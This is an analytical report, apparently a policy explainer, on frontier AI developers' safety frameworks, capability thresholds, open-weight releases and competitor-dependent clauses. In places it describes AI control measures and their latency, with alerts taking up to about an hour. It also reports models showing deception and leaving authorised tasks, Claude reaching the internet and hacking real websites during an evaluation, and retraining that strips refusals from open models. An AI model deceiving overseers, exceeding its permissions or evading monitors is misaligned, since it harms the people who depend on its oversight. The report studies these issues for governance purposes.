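| **Google, automation** | The model can fully automate the work of any of Google's AI research teams at comparable cost | SL4 security; safeguards before release and before risky internal use |
| **Anthropic** | The model could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation | The company's own safety plan; a delay only in two cases that depend on competitors |

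OpenAI's two levels, High and Critical, are far apart. OpenAI treats High as an early sign that self-improvement may be speeding up, and as the point by which it should have made significant progress on the safeguards it will need later. To reach Critical by the speed test, OpenAI would have to make a leap like that from o1 to o3 in about four weeks instead of about twenty, and keep up that pace for several months. Four months at that speed would equal 20 months of progress at the 2024 rate, so its models could advance a great deal before OpenAI was sure that one had met the test. The other test, a superhuman research agent, should give an earlier warning, but only if OpenAI recognises such an agent when it has one.

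Anthropic's threshold is easier to reach, since it requires progress to double rather than increase fivefold. If automation tripled the normal speed at which a company's models improve, the company would probably cross Anthropic's threshold but still fall well short of OpenAI's speed test. However, OpenAI's rule requires more once a model crosses the threshold.

Google's automation level is harder to compare, partly because "any" team is ambiguous. If it means at least one team, a model would cross Google's threshold by replacing a single specialised group, long before it could replace Anthropic's whole research staff. If it means every team, the two companies' thresholds are similar apart from the cost limit.

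The idea of doubling the speed of progress also needs some care. In Anthropic's example of a 9-fold gain in a normal year, an 18-fold gain would not count as a doubling, because each year's gains multiply the last. If G is the gain in one year, the number of years of normal progress it represents is

ln G / ln 9

For an 18-fold gain, this is about 1.3 years. For an 81-fold gain, it is exactly 2.

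### Anthropic's changing definition

In version 3.0 of its policy, from February 2026, Anthropic asked whether AI could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". It later acknowledged that this could mean either that models were improving twice as fast or that researchers had become twice as productive. In version 3.1, from April, it chose the first meaning. The two can be very different, since researchers who write code twice as fast may still have to wait for the same chips to run their experiments.

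The July revision, in turn, ruled out a crossing when overall progress stays constant, however much AI tools are speeding up research.

If a company's researchers had become twice as productive but its models were improving only 1.3 times as fast as before, a critic could have argued in March that it had crossed Anthropic's threshold, but the same evidence would clearly have fallen short in May. Anthropic called the April revision a clarification, and it may well be what the company had meant all along. Still, both revisions ruled out interpretations that would have made the threshold easier to cross, so an announcement in February that a model was below the threshold doesn't mean quite the same thing as one in August.

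The rewrite in February made comparison harder still. Anthropic's previous policy also had a lower threshold, for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but wrote that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, it replaced the whole policy. The current version has no entry-level threshold, although Anthropic acknowledges in it that earlier and more easily measured thresholds might be sensible. Outsiders therefore can't track whether or when later models crossed the old threshold.

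Anthropic took a precaution, much as it had with biological weapons. When it released Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model that was clearly more capable, so that it wouldn't have to rely only on subjective judgements about the threshold.

### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

In its August Risk Report, Anthropic said it did not believe that its models had reached the automated-research threshold. It invited METR to investigate, and METR spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing staff, as Rodriguez recounts in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

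In findings published on 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). More training compute did not explain the change. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, but stressed that this figure was uncertain. It also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training by itself.

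On Anthropic's scale, 1.9 times normal progress would be about a 65-fold gain in a year, compared with 81-fold for a doubling. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, progress without it would be about 1.2 times the old rate. The best estimate is therefore just below the threshold, but the confidence interval extends well above it.

METR's Ajeya Cotra thinks the threshold "has already been crossed", as thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. There is a good case for this view, because Anthropic counts a doubling that it observes or expects, and automation only has to be a plausible cause of much of it. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration, and METR found no convincing evidence of major bottlenecks over the next year.

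Anthropic, by contrast, requires a doubling of the fastest sustained rate of progress it has seen without significant help from AI. That could be a harder test than a comparison with the average rate before October 2025.

Outsiders can't settle the question because Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence on what was causing the acceleration. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said many of METR's conclusions matched his own and promised a report on where the company stood in relation to its policy.

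Even if Anthropic announced a crossing, its policy wouldn't automatically stop anything.

### OpenAI's pauses in August 2026

OpenAI faced a similar decision in August, about cyberattacks rather than automated research. It could not rule out that Astra was Critical, so it paused all internal work with the model that didn't meet stricter security requirements.

This was narrower than the halt that OpenAI's rule for Critical models describes, since the company applied the rule job by job. Some Astra training continued because it met the new requirements, while many other jobs waited. This is a reasonable way to apply the rule, but it let OpenAI keep developing a possibly Critical model before all the new controls were in place.

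In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI describes the two-week pause in reinforcement learning as a response to the Hugging Face breach, and the threshold wasn't the main reason for that pause either. The company restarted its largest planned run on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September.

During these weeks, OpenAI began rebuilding the systems in which it trains and tests models. Jobs that run model-written code now need stronger isolation, and OpenAI set up its networks so that breaking out of one job would not be enough for a model to reach the internet or other internal networks. The company moved safety research to the new systems first, so this research could resume before much of the work on making models more capable.

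OpenAI also expanded its monitoring. Detectors now check a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If a model seems to have violated a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm. If they can't, they should pause the work. So in a bad case, a model could act for about an hour before anyone stopped it.

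By November, OpenAI had made this faster. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026) reports that a training job now stops automatically if the monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, and that OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order. When a problem still needs a human decision, making it will probably take much longer than the shutdown.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute being monitored, which is the computing power models use to produce their output. Constantin called this "a fifth of the machine", but the increase for a whole training run should be smaller, because only part of the run's computing power goes to producing output. If that part is 60%, for example, monitoring adds about 12% to the total. This is still a large amount of computing power, and a competitor that skipped the monitoring could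 use it to make its models better.

### A review at every stage

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September. *The Wall Street Journal* reported at the time, according to Reuters, that the model had shown more deception and more trouble staying within authorised tasks.

In November, OpenAI described a process that could catch such a model earlier. Development now has three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage.

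OpenAI relies on different protections as a model moves from research to internal use. During research, it knows least about whether the model is aligned, so it depends mainly on isolation and monitoring, and it trains frontier models without live internet access. It also has its strongest models try to escape from the isolated environments to find weaknesses. When employees start using a model for practical work, they have to give it more access, so its alignment matters more. OpenAI monitors all internal uses that involve tools.

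This improves on the 2025 framework because the decision to let employees use a model gets its own review, whether or not the model has crossed a threshold. A deceptive model that was only moderately good at hacking could fail the review. But the process leaves OpenAI a lot of discretion. Its Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, whereas under the published framework the group assesses the safeguards for any model that crosses a threshold.

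### Anthropic's threshold for misaligned models

Anthropic has a separate threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings. It applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that are at least moderately able to pursue goals and deceive people. A system crosses the threshold if it could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially and irreversibly more likely. For now, Anthropic thinks this is most relevant inside AI companies, where a model could interfere with the training of its successors or with evidence about their safety.

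Unlike most capability thresholds, this one depends partly on how a company uses its model. A company could cross it without training a new model, by letting an existing model approve the changes it makes to the code for training the next one.

At this threshold, Anthropic promises to publish what it knows about its models' abilities and tendencies, how it monitors them, and how much risk remains. It recommends that every frontier developer make a strong argument that its models will not carry out such sabotage. The argument can at first rely on the models not being capable enough, but later it will probably need limits on what the models can access, evidence from monitoring, and signs that they have no tendency to deceive people.

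Google's tracked level for loss of control is similar but focuses on what a model can do rather than how much access it has. OpenAI has no threshold for misalignment, but it proposes in its framework a report on safeguards against misalignment once a model reaches High or Critical capability in another area.

Anthropic's August Risk Report rated the risk from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in February, according to the Japanese technology site ITmedia (2026). The analysis divides the risk into misalignment the company already knows about, unknown misalignment that affects a model's behaviour broadly, and unknown misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. For each kind, the risk is

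P × h × u

where P is the probability that the misalignment exists, h the harm it would be expected to cause, and u the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. If P were 5% and monitoring prevented 90% of the harm, the remaining risk would be 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.5% of h. If monitoring prevented only half of the harm, the risk would be 2.5% of h, five times as much. (These numbers are invented.)

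Anthropic's conclusion also depends heavily on its claim that its models are unlikely to be good at doing harmful things covertly. The company acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were wrong. thezvi thinks the claim is probably true for now but doubts that Anthropic would notice every problem. Only a later review discovered that Claude had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times in one evaluation and had hacked real websites in three incidents.

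### METR's review

METR reviewed this part of the Risk Report on 20 October 2026, in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Its best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had concluded, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

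METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public report, and these led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report would probably have been too optimistic about monitoring, which is the part of the argument that matters most as models improve.

Anthropic's policy did not require this review because the company had not declared that any model had crossed the automated-research threshold. METR (2026) had also reviewed the automated-research section of Anthropic's February report. Anthropic deserves credit for inviting this scrutiny, but its policy would allow it to decline the next review unless the Long-Term Benefit Trust asked for one or a model crossed the threshold.

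Anthropic has other written rules, but they may not fill this gap. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, cites Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, who points out that its separate compliance framework has no binding provisions on internal deployment. The company can still do more than its rules require, and in November it announced that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, as Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

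METR considers the risk low today mainly because of the limits of Anthropic's models, so its assessment may not hold for long. Two weeks after publishing the review, METR reported that those models were improving almost twice as fast as before. Unless Anthropic's monitoring improves at a similar pace, the risk could become much harder to dismiss within a few model generations.

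## Open-weight models, where access cannot be controlled

Nearly all the safeguards covered so far depend on the developer controlling the model. A developer that publishes the weights gives up that control permanently, because anyone who downloads them can do what a thief could do with a stolen copy.

Hardware isn't much of an obstacle to running a copy. Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open on 15 October 2026. The model has 816 billion parameters, but two linked Mac Studio desktop computers can run it, according to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance*.

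### What is left after publication

| Safeguard | On the developer's own service | On a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| **Filters on prompts and answers** | The developer runs them | Work only if the person running the copy adds them |
| **Monitoring, bans and identity checks** | The developer can cut a user off | None |
| **Training to refuse** | Works unless a jailbreak defeats it | Lasts until someone retrains the model |
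| **Leaving out dangerous knowledge** | Limits what any user can learn | Lasts until someone teaches the model the missing material |
| **Licence terms** | The developer can close an account | The developer can sue a violator it manages to identify |
| **Repairs to newly found flaws** | Reach every user | Users can keep the old version |

Training an open-weight model to refuse offers little protection against a determined misuser. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reported that a little extra training, which rewarded an open-weight model for answering unsafe prompts, cut its refusal rate to nearly 0% while preserving its general abilities. Most misusers wouldn't have to do this training themselves. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, September 2025) reported that thousands of "uncensored"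 versions of advanced open models were already available on Hugging Face.

A capability threshold can therefore only govern what a developer does before it publishes the weights. It can forbid publication, or require the developer to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model or to test the model after modifying it as a determined misuser would.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI ran a test of the last kind before it released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, in August 2025. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company asked whether an attacker could retrain the larger model to reach the High threshold in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

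Wallace and colleagues took the role of an attacker who had technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars but couldn't build such a model from scratch. After removing the model's refusals, they trained one version to research biology with a web browser, using data from experts and laboratory protocols into which another model had inserted errors. They trained a second version on 264 hacking challenges.

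On one of OpenAI's own tests, the biology version scored one point higher than o3, a closed OpenAI model below the High threshold. It scored lower than o3 on OpenAI's other tests. On SecureBio's tests, it did about as well as o3 and scored three to five points higher than the Chinese open model DeepSeek R1.

The hacking version improved very little and stayed below o3. Neither model could complete any of the simulated networks without hints. The hacking version mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up too soon, so more practice at hacking didn't help much. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional ones. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching public code for flaws, but would risk discovery when attacking a live system.

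OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High in either area, and the company published the weights.

This was a much better test than measuring how often the released version refuses. But OpenAI was less cautious about the result than about GPT-5 the same month. It treated GPT-5 as High in biology as a precaution, although SecureBio had found that GPT-5, too, was about as capable as o3. OpenAI's own tests may justify some of the difference, since the retrained gpt-oss scored below o3 on most of them.

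A High rating for GPT-5 meant adding filters, which OpenAI knew how to do. The same rating for gpt-oss would have required safeguards that still worked on a downloaded copy, and would probably have prevented the release. OpenAI therefore had a stronger incentive to find gpt-oss below the threshold, even though it could later correct a mistake about GPT-5 but not one about gpt-oss.

OpenAI had also tried to limit gpt-oss's knowledge by filtering hazardous material from its training data and cutting several biology datasets by about half. To test whether the cut worked, the researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained on the full datasets, and found that gpt-oss was no worse at biology.

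Halving the data is a weak version of this safeguard, though, so the result doesn't rule out that more thorough removal would work. *Deep ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) concluded that filtering training data can build tamper-resistant safeguards into open-weight models. An attacker could still try to train the model on the missing documents.

### Meta's rules and its closed models

In April 2026, Meta replaced its original framework with version 2 of its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. Under the original, the instruction for a model at the High threshold was "Do not release". It is now "Deploy with mitigations", which allows deployment once safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower. Meta also made the thresholds easier to reach. A model now reaches them if it would "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe, whereas before it had to "uniquely enable" one.

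The new instruction gives Meta more freedom with closed models. It may make less difference to open models, because Meta promises to test them against attackers who can retrain them. If retraining removes the safeguards, the risk is still High and Meta can't publish the weights. It could offer the same model through its own products with filters, since it rates each planned type of release separately.

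For cyberattacks, Meta starts with simple hacking challenges. A model that solves at least 75% of any category within ten attempts needs closer study, and it provisionally counts as High until it has faced harder tests. If all the challenges were equally hard and each attempt were independent, a model could reach that threshold with a success rate of only 13% per attempt, because 1 − 0.87¹⁰ is about 75%. One way to confirm the High rating is for the model to take over a realistic company network without setting off any alarms. Completing AISI's The Last Ones wouldn't be enough, because models could set off alarms there without penalty.

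Meta's example for biology is less suitable for open weights. Under it, a model would be acceptable if it refused or safely answered at least 80% of dangerous requests, and at least 40% when users tried typical attacks on its safeguards. These figures could be reasonable for a chatbot with other protections, but they offer little reassurance about a model that anyone can retrain to refuse almost nothing. Meta gives no corresponding figure for a model after retraining.

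Free Press Journal's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open, An 816-Billion-Parameter Open-Weight AI Model* reports that Meta gave the open version extra safety training to make it harder to misuse when there are no outside guardrails. That should stop some casual misuse. Mint reports that the model also met release criteria based on what Meta now calls its Superintelligence Scaling Framework.

Meta no longer releases the weights of its most advanced model. Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) reported that in August 2026 Meta planned to open the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market. By the time Muse Spark Open came out in October, Meta had launched a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, and kept it closed. Meta's Alexandr Wang said that the company generally doesn't open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons, according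 to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. This informal policy probably does more than the framework to keep Meta's most dangerous capabilities out of open-weight models, but Meta could drop it without breaking a written commitment.

### Amazon, Mistral and the Chinese developers

Amazon released Ergo, its first open-weight model developed in-house, on 1 December 2026. Users may retrain and redistribute it if they follow Amazon's acceptable use policy, according to Business Standard's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model*. That gives Amazon a legal claim against people who misuse the model but no way to notice them. Amazon doesn't store Ergo's prompts and answers even on its own cloud service, which protects customers' privacy but leaves less evidence for anyone investigating misuse. Amazon has at least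 published a framework with capability thresholds.

France's Mistral AI had no such framework when METR compiled its index in December 2025. It released a public preview of Mistral Large 4 on 6 October 2026. Over the next three weeks it tested the model with cybersecurity leaders, vetted partners and state authorities, according to The Tribune's *Mistral launches 1-trillion-parameter Large 4 model, plans open-weight release by month-end*. It published the weights on 29 October.

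A preview is a sensible precaution, because the developer can still withdraw the model if testers find something alarming. But Mistral had already promised to publish the weights by the end of the month, and without a written threshold, outsiders couldn't tell what finding would have led it to withhold them. news.at's *Mistral Large 4* reports that Mistral acknowledges the model could make real attacks easier.

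*Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026), from the Russian technology site ixbt.com, reports that Mistral's trillion-parameter model refused 96.6% of malicious requests on average in Mistral's tests, the highest rate the company found among open models. The article also reports Mistral's warning that the filters on its own service don't automatically come with the download. Companies that run the model themselves have to supply their own filters.

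Six signatories of the Seoul commitments had no framework in METR's index: Mistral, 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI (now Z.AI). IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Zhu's September 2026 list of twelve developers with published frameworks included none of these eight.

Those twelve and these eight make up all twenty signatories, so DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, never made the Seoul promise. Within weeks of the gpt-oss release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations, according to Özcan and colleagues. They may have tested the models privately. Z.AI has gone further by helping to write guidance for open-weight developers, but the guidance is general and doesn't commit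 the company to anything.

This matters outside China because Chinese open models are among the strongest. News.at reports that Mistral's own documentation for Large 4 ranks them above Large 4 on Artificial Analysis' index of general ability.

### How far open models are behind

In September 2025, Özcan and colleagues put the best open models about 15% behind closed ones in performance. The time open models take to catch up is a more useful measure for safety. The retrained gpt-oss matched o3 on SecureBio's biology tests in August 2025, four months after o3's release.

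Amazon's software engineering test gives a rough estimate of how far open models trailed closed ones in late 2026. Ergo, an open model, scored 65.4, according to Business Standard, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, announced in April, but behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. On this test, open models were therefore about three to eight months behind. However, Amazon designed the test itself, and a model that is good at writing software isn't necessarily as good at attacking it.

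If the delay is similar for hacking, an open model could match GPT-6 Astra by about May 2027. OpenAI's refusals, account limits and vetting would still restrict Astra, but an attacker could download the open model and remove its safeguards. A closed developer's access controls would have delayed the wide availability of these hacking capabilities by several months, but not prevented it.

Those months are still valuable. Anthropic's Glasswing partners had about two months to fix their software before a model of the same class became publicly available. Developers of open models could extend the delay by keeping their most dangerous models closed, as Meta now does.

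### What attackers already use

In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, some of which broke into systems or put services out of action. The attackers combined automated hacking tools with cheap open models or with access to AI models from illegal resellers, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*. ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* reports that, according to the centre's annual review, Russian hackers have been adapting and retraining open models instead of developing their own.

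This is good evidence that attackers find open models useful. It doesn't show how much of the rise these models caused, because the centre also blamed illegal resellers, whose customers may well have been using closed models. Free hacking tools such as Artex and Cairn, which also appeared in 2026 according to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*, could account for part of the increase.

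The attacks also do not show that open models have crossed a threshold like OpenAI's High. The attackers exploited simple weaknesses, such as easily guessed passwords, and the main change was that they worked faster. Keeping the newest models closed would have done little to stop them, since older models were good enough.

### The case for publishing

Publishing weights also helps defenders and researchers. A hospital that couldn't join Glasswing can download Mistral Large 4 and search its own systems for flaws without revealing them to an AI company. Researchers with enough computing power could repeat OpenAI's experiment on gpt-oss to check the result, which they can't do with a closed model unless its developer lets them.

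Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in August 2026 that a handful of companies shouldn't control powerful AI. Governments can also cut off access to closed models. In June, according to ixbt.com, the United States temporarily restricted the distribution of models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A European company that already had an open model's weights could have kept using that model. Zuckerberg's argument fits Meta's own practice less well, because the company keeps Muse Wonder to itself.

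Supporters of open release can also argue that publishing another model adds little danger when similar ones are already public. OpenAI's results support this for gpt-oss, since on most biology tests at least one existing open model scored about as well. The true difference may have been even smaller, because OpenAI hadn't retrained the existing models to bring out their full abilities.

The argument that an open model adds little risk when similar models are already available is strong for a single release, and several frameworks let developers take it into account. It is much weaker as a permanent rule. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of open releases could gradually reach High or even Critical capability without any one of them being a clear step up. They therefore recommend that developers also consider a model's absolute risk, however many similar models people can already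 download.

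## Rules that depend on what competitors do

A developer that judges its model by what other models already make possible lets its competitors influence its safety decisions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all allow for this in their frameworks, but in different ways. OpenAI specifies when it may weaken its safeguards because of a competitor, whereas Anthropic specifies when it must do more. Google DeepMind mainly warns that its protections will do little for society unless other developers adopt similar ones.

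### What the clauses allow and require

| Developer | The situation | What the developer may or must do |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | A competitor has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | May lower the safeguards it requires in that area, on certain conditions |
| **Anthropic** | It has, or will soon have, a model past the automated-research threshold, and no competitor is close | Must delay as needed until it can strongly argue that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
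| | Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make that argument | Must delay as needed until its protection is at least as good as theirs |
| | A competitor has a much better safeguard that would cost Anthropic no more to adopt | Must make a significant effort to match it, but needn't delay |
| **Google** | Similar models are already available elsewhere | May take them and their safeguards into account when judging its own |

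OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" what the competitor has done before it lowers its own safeguards. It must also judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's, and share information to support the claim that they are more protective.

OpenAI's framework could also allow weaker safeguards in a less visible way. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. The framework doesn't attach the same conditions to this judgement, so the group could accept a weaker filter partly because a competitor's model is available, and OpenAI might not have to announce that it had lowered its standards.

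Anthropic's two commitments to delay leave out an important case. If Anthropic and several competitors were about to automate AI research, and all but one competitor had strong safeguards, neither commitment would apply, because Anthropic wouldn't be clearly in the lead and its competitors wouldn't all be careful. If Anthropic had four close competitors and each independently had an 80% chance of being able to show that it was careful, the chance that all four could do so would be 0.8⁴, or about 41%. Anthropic also acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

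Anthropic's earlier promise to pause was conditional too. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, traces how an escape clause in a footnote changed. In 2023 the clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. In the second version of the policy, it covered any competitor that had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic could then lower its own safeguards, though it promised to press the US government to regulate the risk. The new policy starts from weaker safeguards than the old one did, and Anthropic can tighten them depending on what competitors do.

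As of early December 2026, no company was publicly known to have invoked one of these clauses. OpenAI would have to announce that it was invoking its clause. When it tightened its controls on Astra in August, it did not cite competitors' conduct as a reason to do less. OpenAI is rewriting its framework, so the clause could change before the company ever uses it.

### Why weaker rules can spread

A developer loses customers when its safety filters block too much, and loses time when a release waits for repairs. If it relaxes these safeguards, it keeps all the gains but bears only part of the added risk, because a catastrophe would also harm its competitors and the public. Amodei, who runs one of the competing companies, accepts in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom.

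The two hypothetical companies, Alder and Birch, show how this could happen. Suppose each expects to make $100 billion if they are equally careful and nothing goes wrong. A company that relaxes its safeguards while the other stays strict releases its products sooner and takes $20 billion of the other's profits. Each company that relaxes also adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe that would wipe out both. The table gives their expected profits in billions of dollars.

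| | Birch is strict | Birch is lax |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder is strict** | Alder 100, Birch 100 | Alder 72, Birch 108 |
| **Alder is lax** | Alder 108, Birch 72 | Alder 80, Birch 80 |

If Birch is strict, Alder can expect 120 × 0.9 = 108 by relaxing, compared with 100 by staying strict. If Birch is lax, Alder can expect 80 by relaxing, compared with 72 by staying strict. Alder therefore does better by relaxing whatever Birch does, and the same is true of Birch. Both end up relaxing and can expect 80 each, with a 20% chance of catastrophe, although both would prefer that they both stay strict and get 100. The table leaves out the public's losses.

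The outcome changes if a lax company could take only $10 billion from a strict one. Alder would then expect $99 billion (110 × 0.9) from relaxing first, and would do better to stay strict. The argument that developers will race to the bottom therefore depends on how much a developer gains by being less careful and how much of the danger it bears itself.

### What changes if companies can check

Now suppose Alder and Birch can inspect each other's safeguards and react before the other has gained anything. Alder announces that it will be strict for as long as Birch is. If Birch relaxes, Alder will too, and Birch will get 80 instead of 108. The threat is credible because Alder does better by relaxing once Birch has. Birch therefore stays strict and gets 100.

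The inspections don't have to be perfect. If Alder catches Birch in time with probability p, Birch can expect

80p + 108(1 − p) = 108 − 28p

from cheating. This is less than 100 whenever p is above 8/28, or about 29%. But Alder must also be able to respond. If it learns the truth only after Birch has won its customers, the inspection has come too late to deter anything.

Real developers know much less about each other. According to the Greek technology site InfoCom (2026), OpenAI said that when it paused training and testing of its most capable models, it didn't know whether other companies applied comparable standards.

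OpenAI's and Anthropic's clauses have opposite effects when the companies can't tell how careful their competitors are. OpenAI must keep its safeguards, because it needs proof that a competitor is careless before it can lower them. Anthropic has no duty to delay under that commitment, because it has to match its competitors only if it has strong evidence that they are careful. Better verification would make it easier for OpenAI to use its clause to lower safeguards, and could turn Anthropic's into a real constraint.

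### A model of three companies racing

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) applies similar reasoning to the speed of AI development. Its model covers the period from when AI can automate machine learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three companies chooses what share of its computing power to use to make its AI models more capable. Arriving earlier improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize, but moving faster leaves less time for safety research. A catastrophe at any company destroys the future profits of all three.

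Gan measures the danger as a cumulative hazard H, which corresponds to a catastrophe probability of 1 − e^(−H). Under a common rule that maximises the companies' joint profits, another month of delay is worthwhile if it reduces H by at least r, the monthly discount rate. A company that is racing needs a reduction of at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of companies, κ measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. The first term is Nr because each company counts only its own share of the danger it creates. The second term reflects the chance to take the prize from a competitor. With three companies, a discount rate of 0.25%, κ at 0.075 and π at 0.5, the total is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%. This is 33 times the figure under the common rule, so racing companies turn down many delays that would benefit them jointly.

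| Scenario | Computing power spent on capability research | Duration | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All three race** | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| **One holds back alone** | 0.06% at that company, 35% at the others | – | 57% |
| **A common rule** | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| **A common rule with at most 12 months' delay** | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

One company acting alone achieves 27% of the reduction in risk that the common rule would. This is a substantial benefit from the restraint of one company in three, though Gan stresses how small it is by comparison. Part of the reduction comes from the other two companies, which slow down when the first drops back.

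But that response isn't guaranteed. If the prize were smaller relative to the rest of the companies' value, a little restraint by one company would make the others speed up. Gan's main scenario is exactly at the point where a little restraint has no effect on the others.

The percentages are illustrations rather than forecasts. The 18 months and the 75% chance of catastrophe are judgements from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing companies spend half their computing power on capability research, then chooses κ to produce that result, so the model isn't evidence that companies race this hard.

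The results also depend on how dangerous a fast race is. If the chance of catastrophe in a fast race were 25% instead of 75%, the common rule would reduce it to about 4%. To accept a delay, racing companies would then need a reduction in hazard only about seven times as large as under the common rule. If the chance were below about 12%, no value of κ would fit the assumed race. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5% to 10%, though the researchers weren't asked specifically about a race at full speed.

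Gan's model applies more directly to pauses than to filters or access controls, because it treats safety effort as fixed. When Gan raised the share of computing power that every company devoted to safety from 5% to 25%, the companies raced faster in response. The chance of catastrophe still fell, but only to about 54%. If real developers did the same, stricter safeguards would help less than expected unless a rule also limited speed.

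One result seems to favour openness. In the model, if all three companies published their research findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. Gan acknowledges that real companies publish late, keep some research private and also inform foreign competitors. Meta, for example, releases the weights of an older model but keeps its newest one closed, which falls far short of publishing all findings immediately.

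### Permission to weaken or honest conditions

OpenAI's clause immediately drew criticism. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) quotes Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the company, who took the clause to mean that "none of what they say about AI safety is carved in stone". Marcus thought it foreshadowed a race to the bottom, and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute said the race was already speeding up.

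The requirement to stay more protective than the competitor does set a lower limit, but that limit could be very low. Suppose five developers have filters that stop 95% of dangerous requests, and a sixth releases an equally capable model whose filter stops only 50%. If the five all had OpenAI's clause, they could each drop to 55% and still be stricter than the sixth. The share of dangerous requests getting through their filters would then rise from 5% to 45%. OpenAI's clause also doesn't require the company to restore its safeguards if the competitor later improves.

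A competitor's open-weight model could weaken this limit further, because anyone can remove its safeguards and almost any filter on a closed model would be more protective. OpenAI would then be bound mainly by its promise not to meaningfully increase the overall risk. The company would itself judge whether it was keeping that promise, and a series of small reductions in its safeguards could each seem harmless.

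In a blog post for the research organisation GovAI about Anthropic's new policy, Williams and Freund give a qualified defence of conditional rules. They argue that if Anthropic had retained its promise to pause and honoured it, it might have fallen behind less careful developers. If it had retained the promise but used the escape clause, they argue, it would have had an incentive to understate the risk its models added. They would rather a company explain the limits of its commitment than make a promise it won't keep.

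The old promise also gave Anthropic a reason not to announce that a model had crossed a threshold, because the announcement could lead to very expensive safeguards or a pause. With less at stake, the company can be more candid. This is a good argument for making the consequences of crossing a threshold less severe, but it doesn't show that they should depend on what competitors do.

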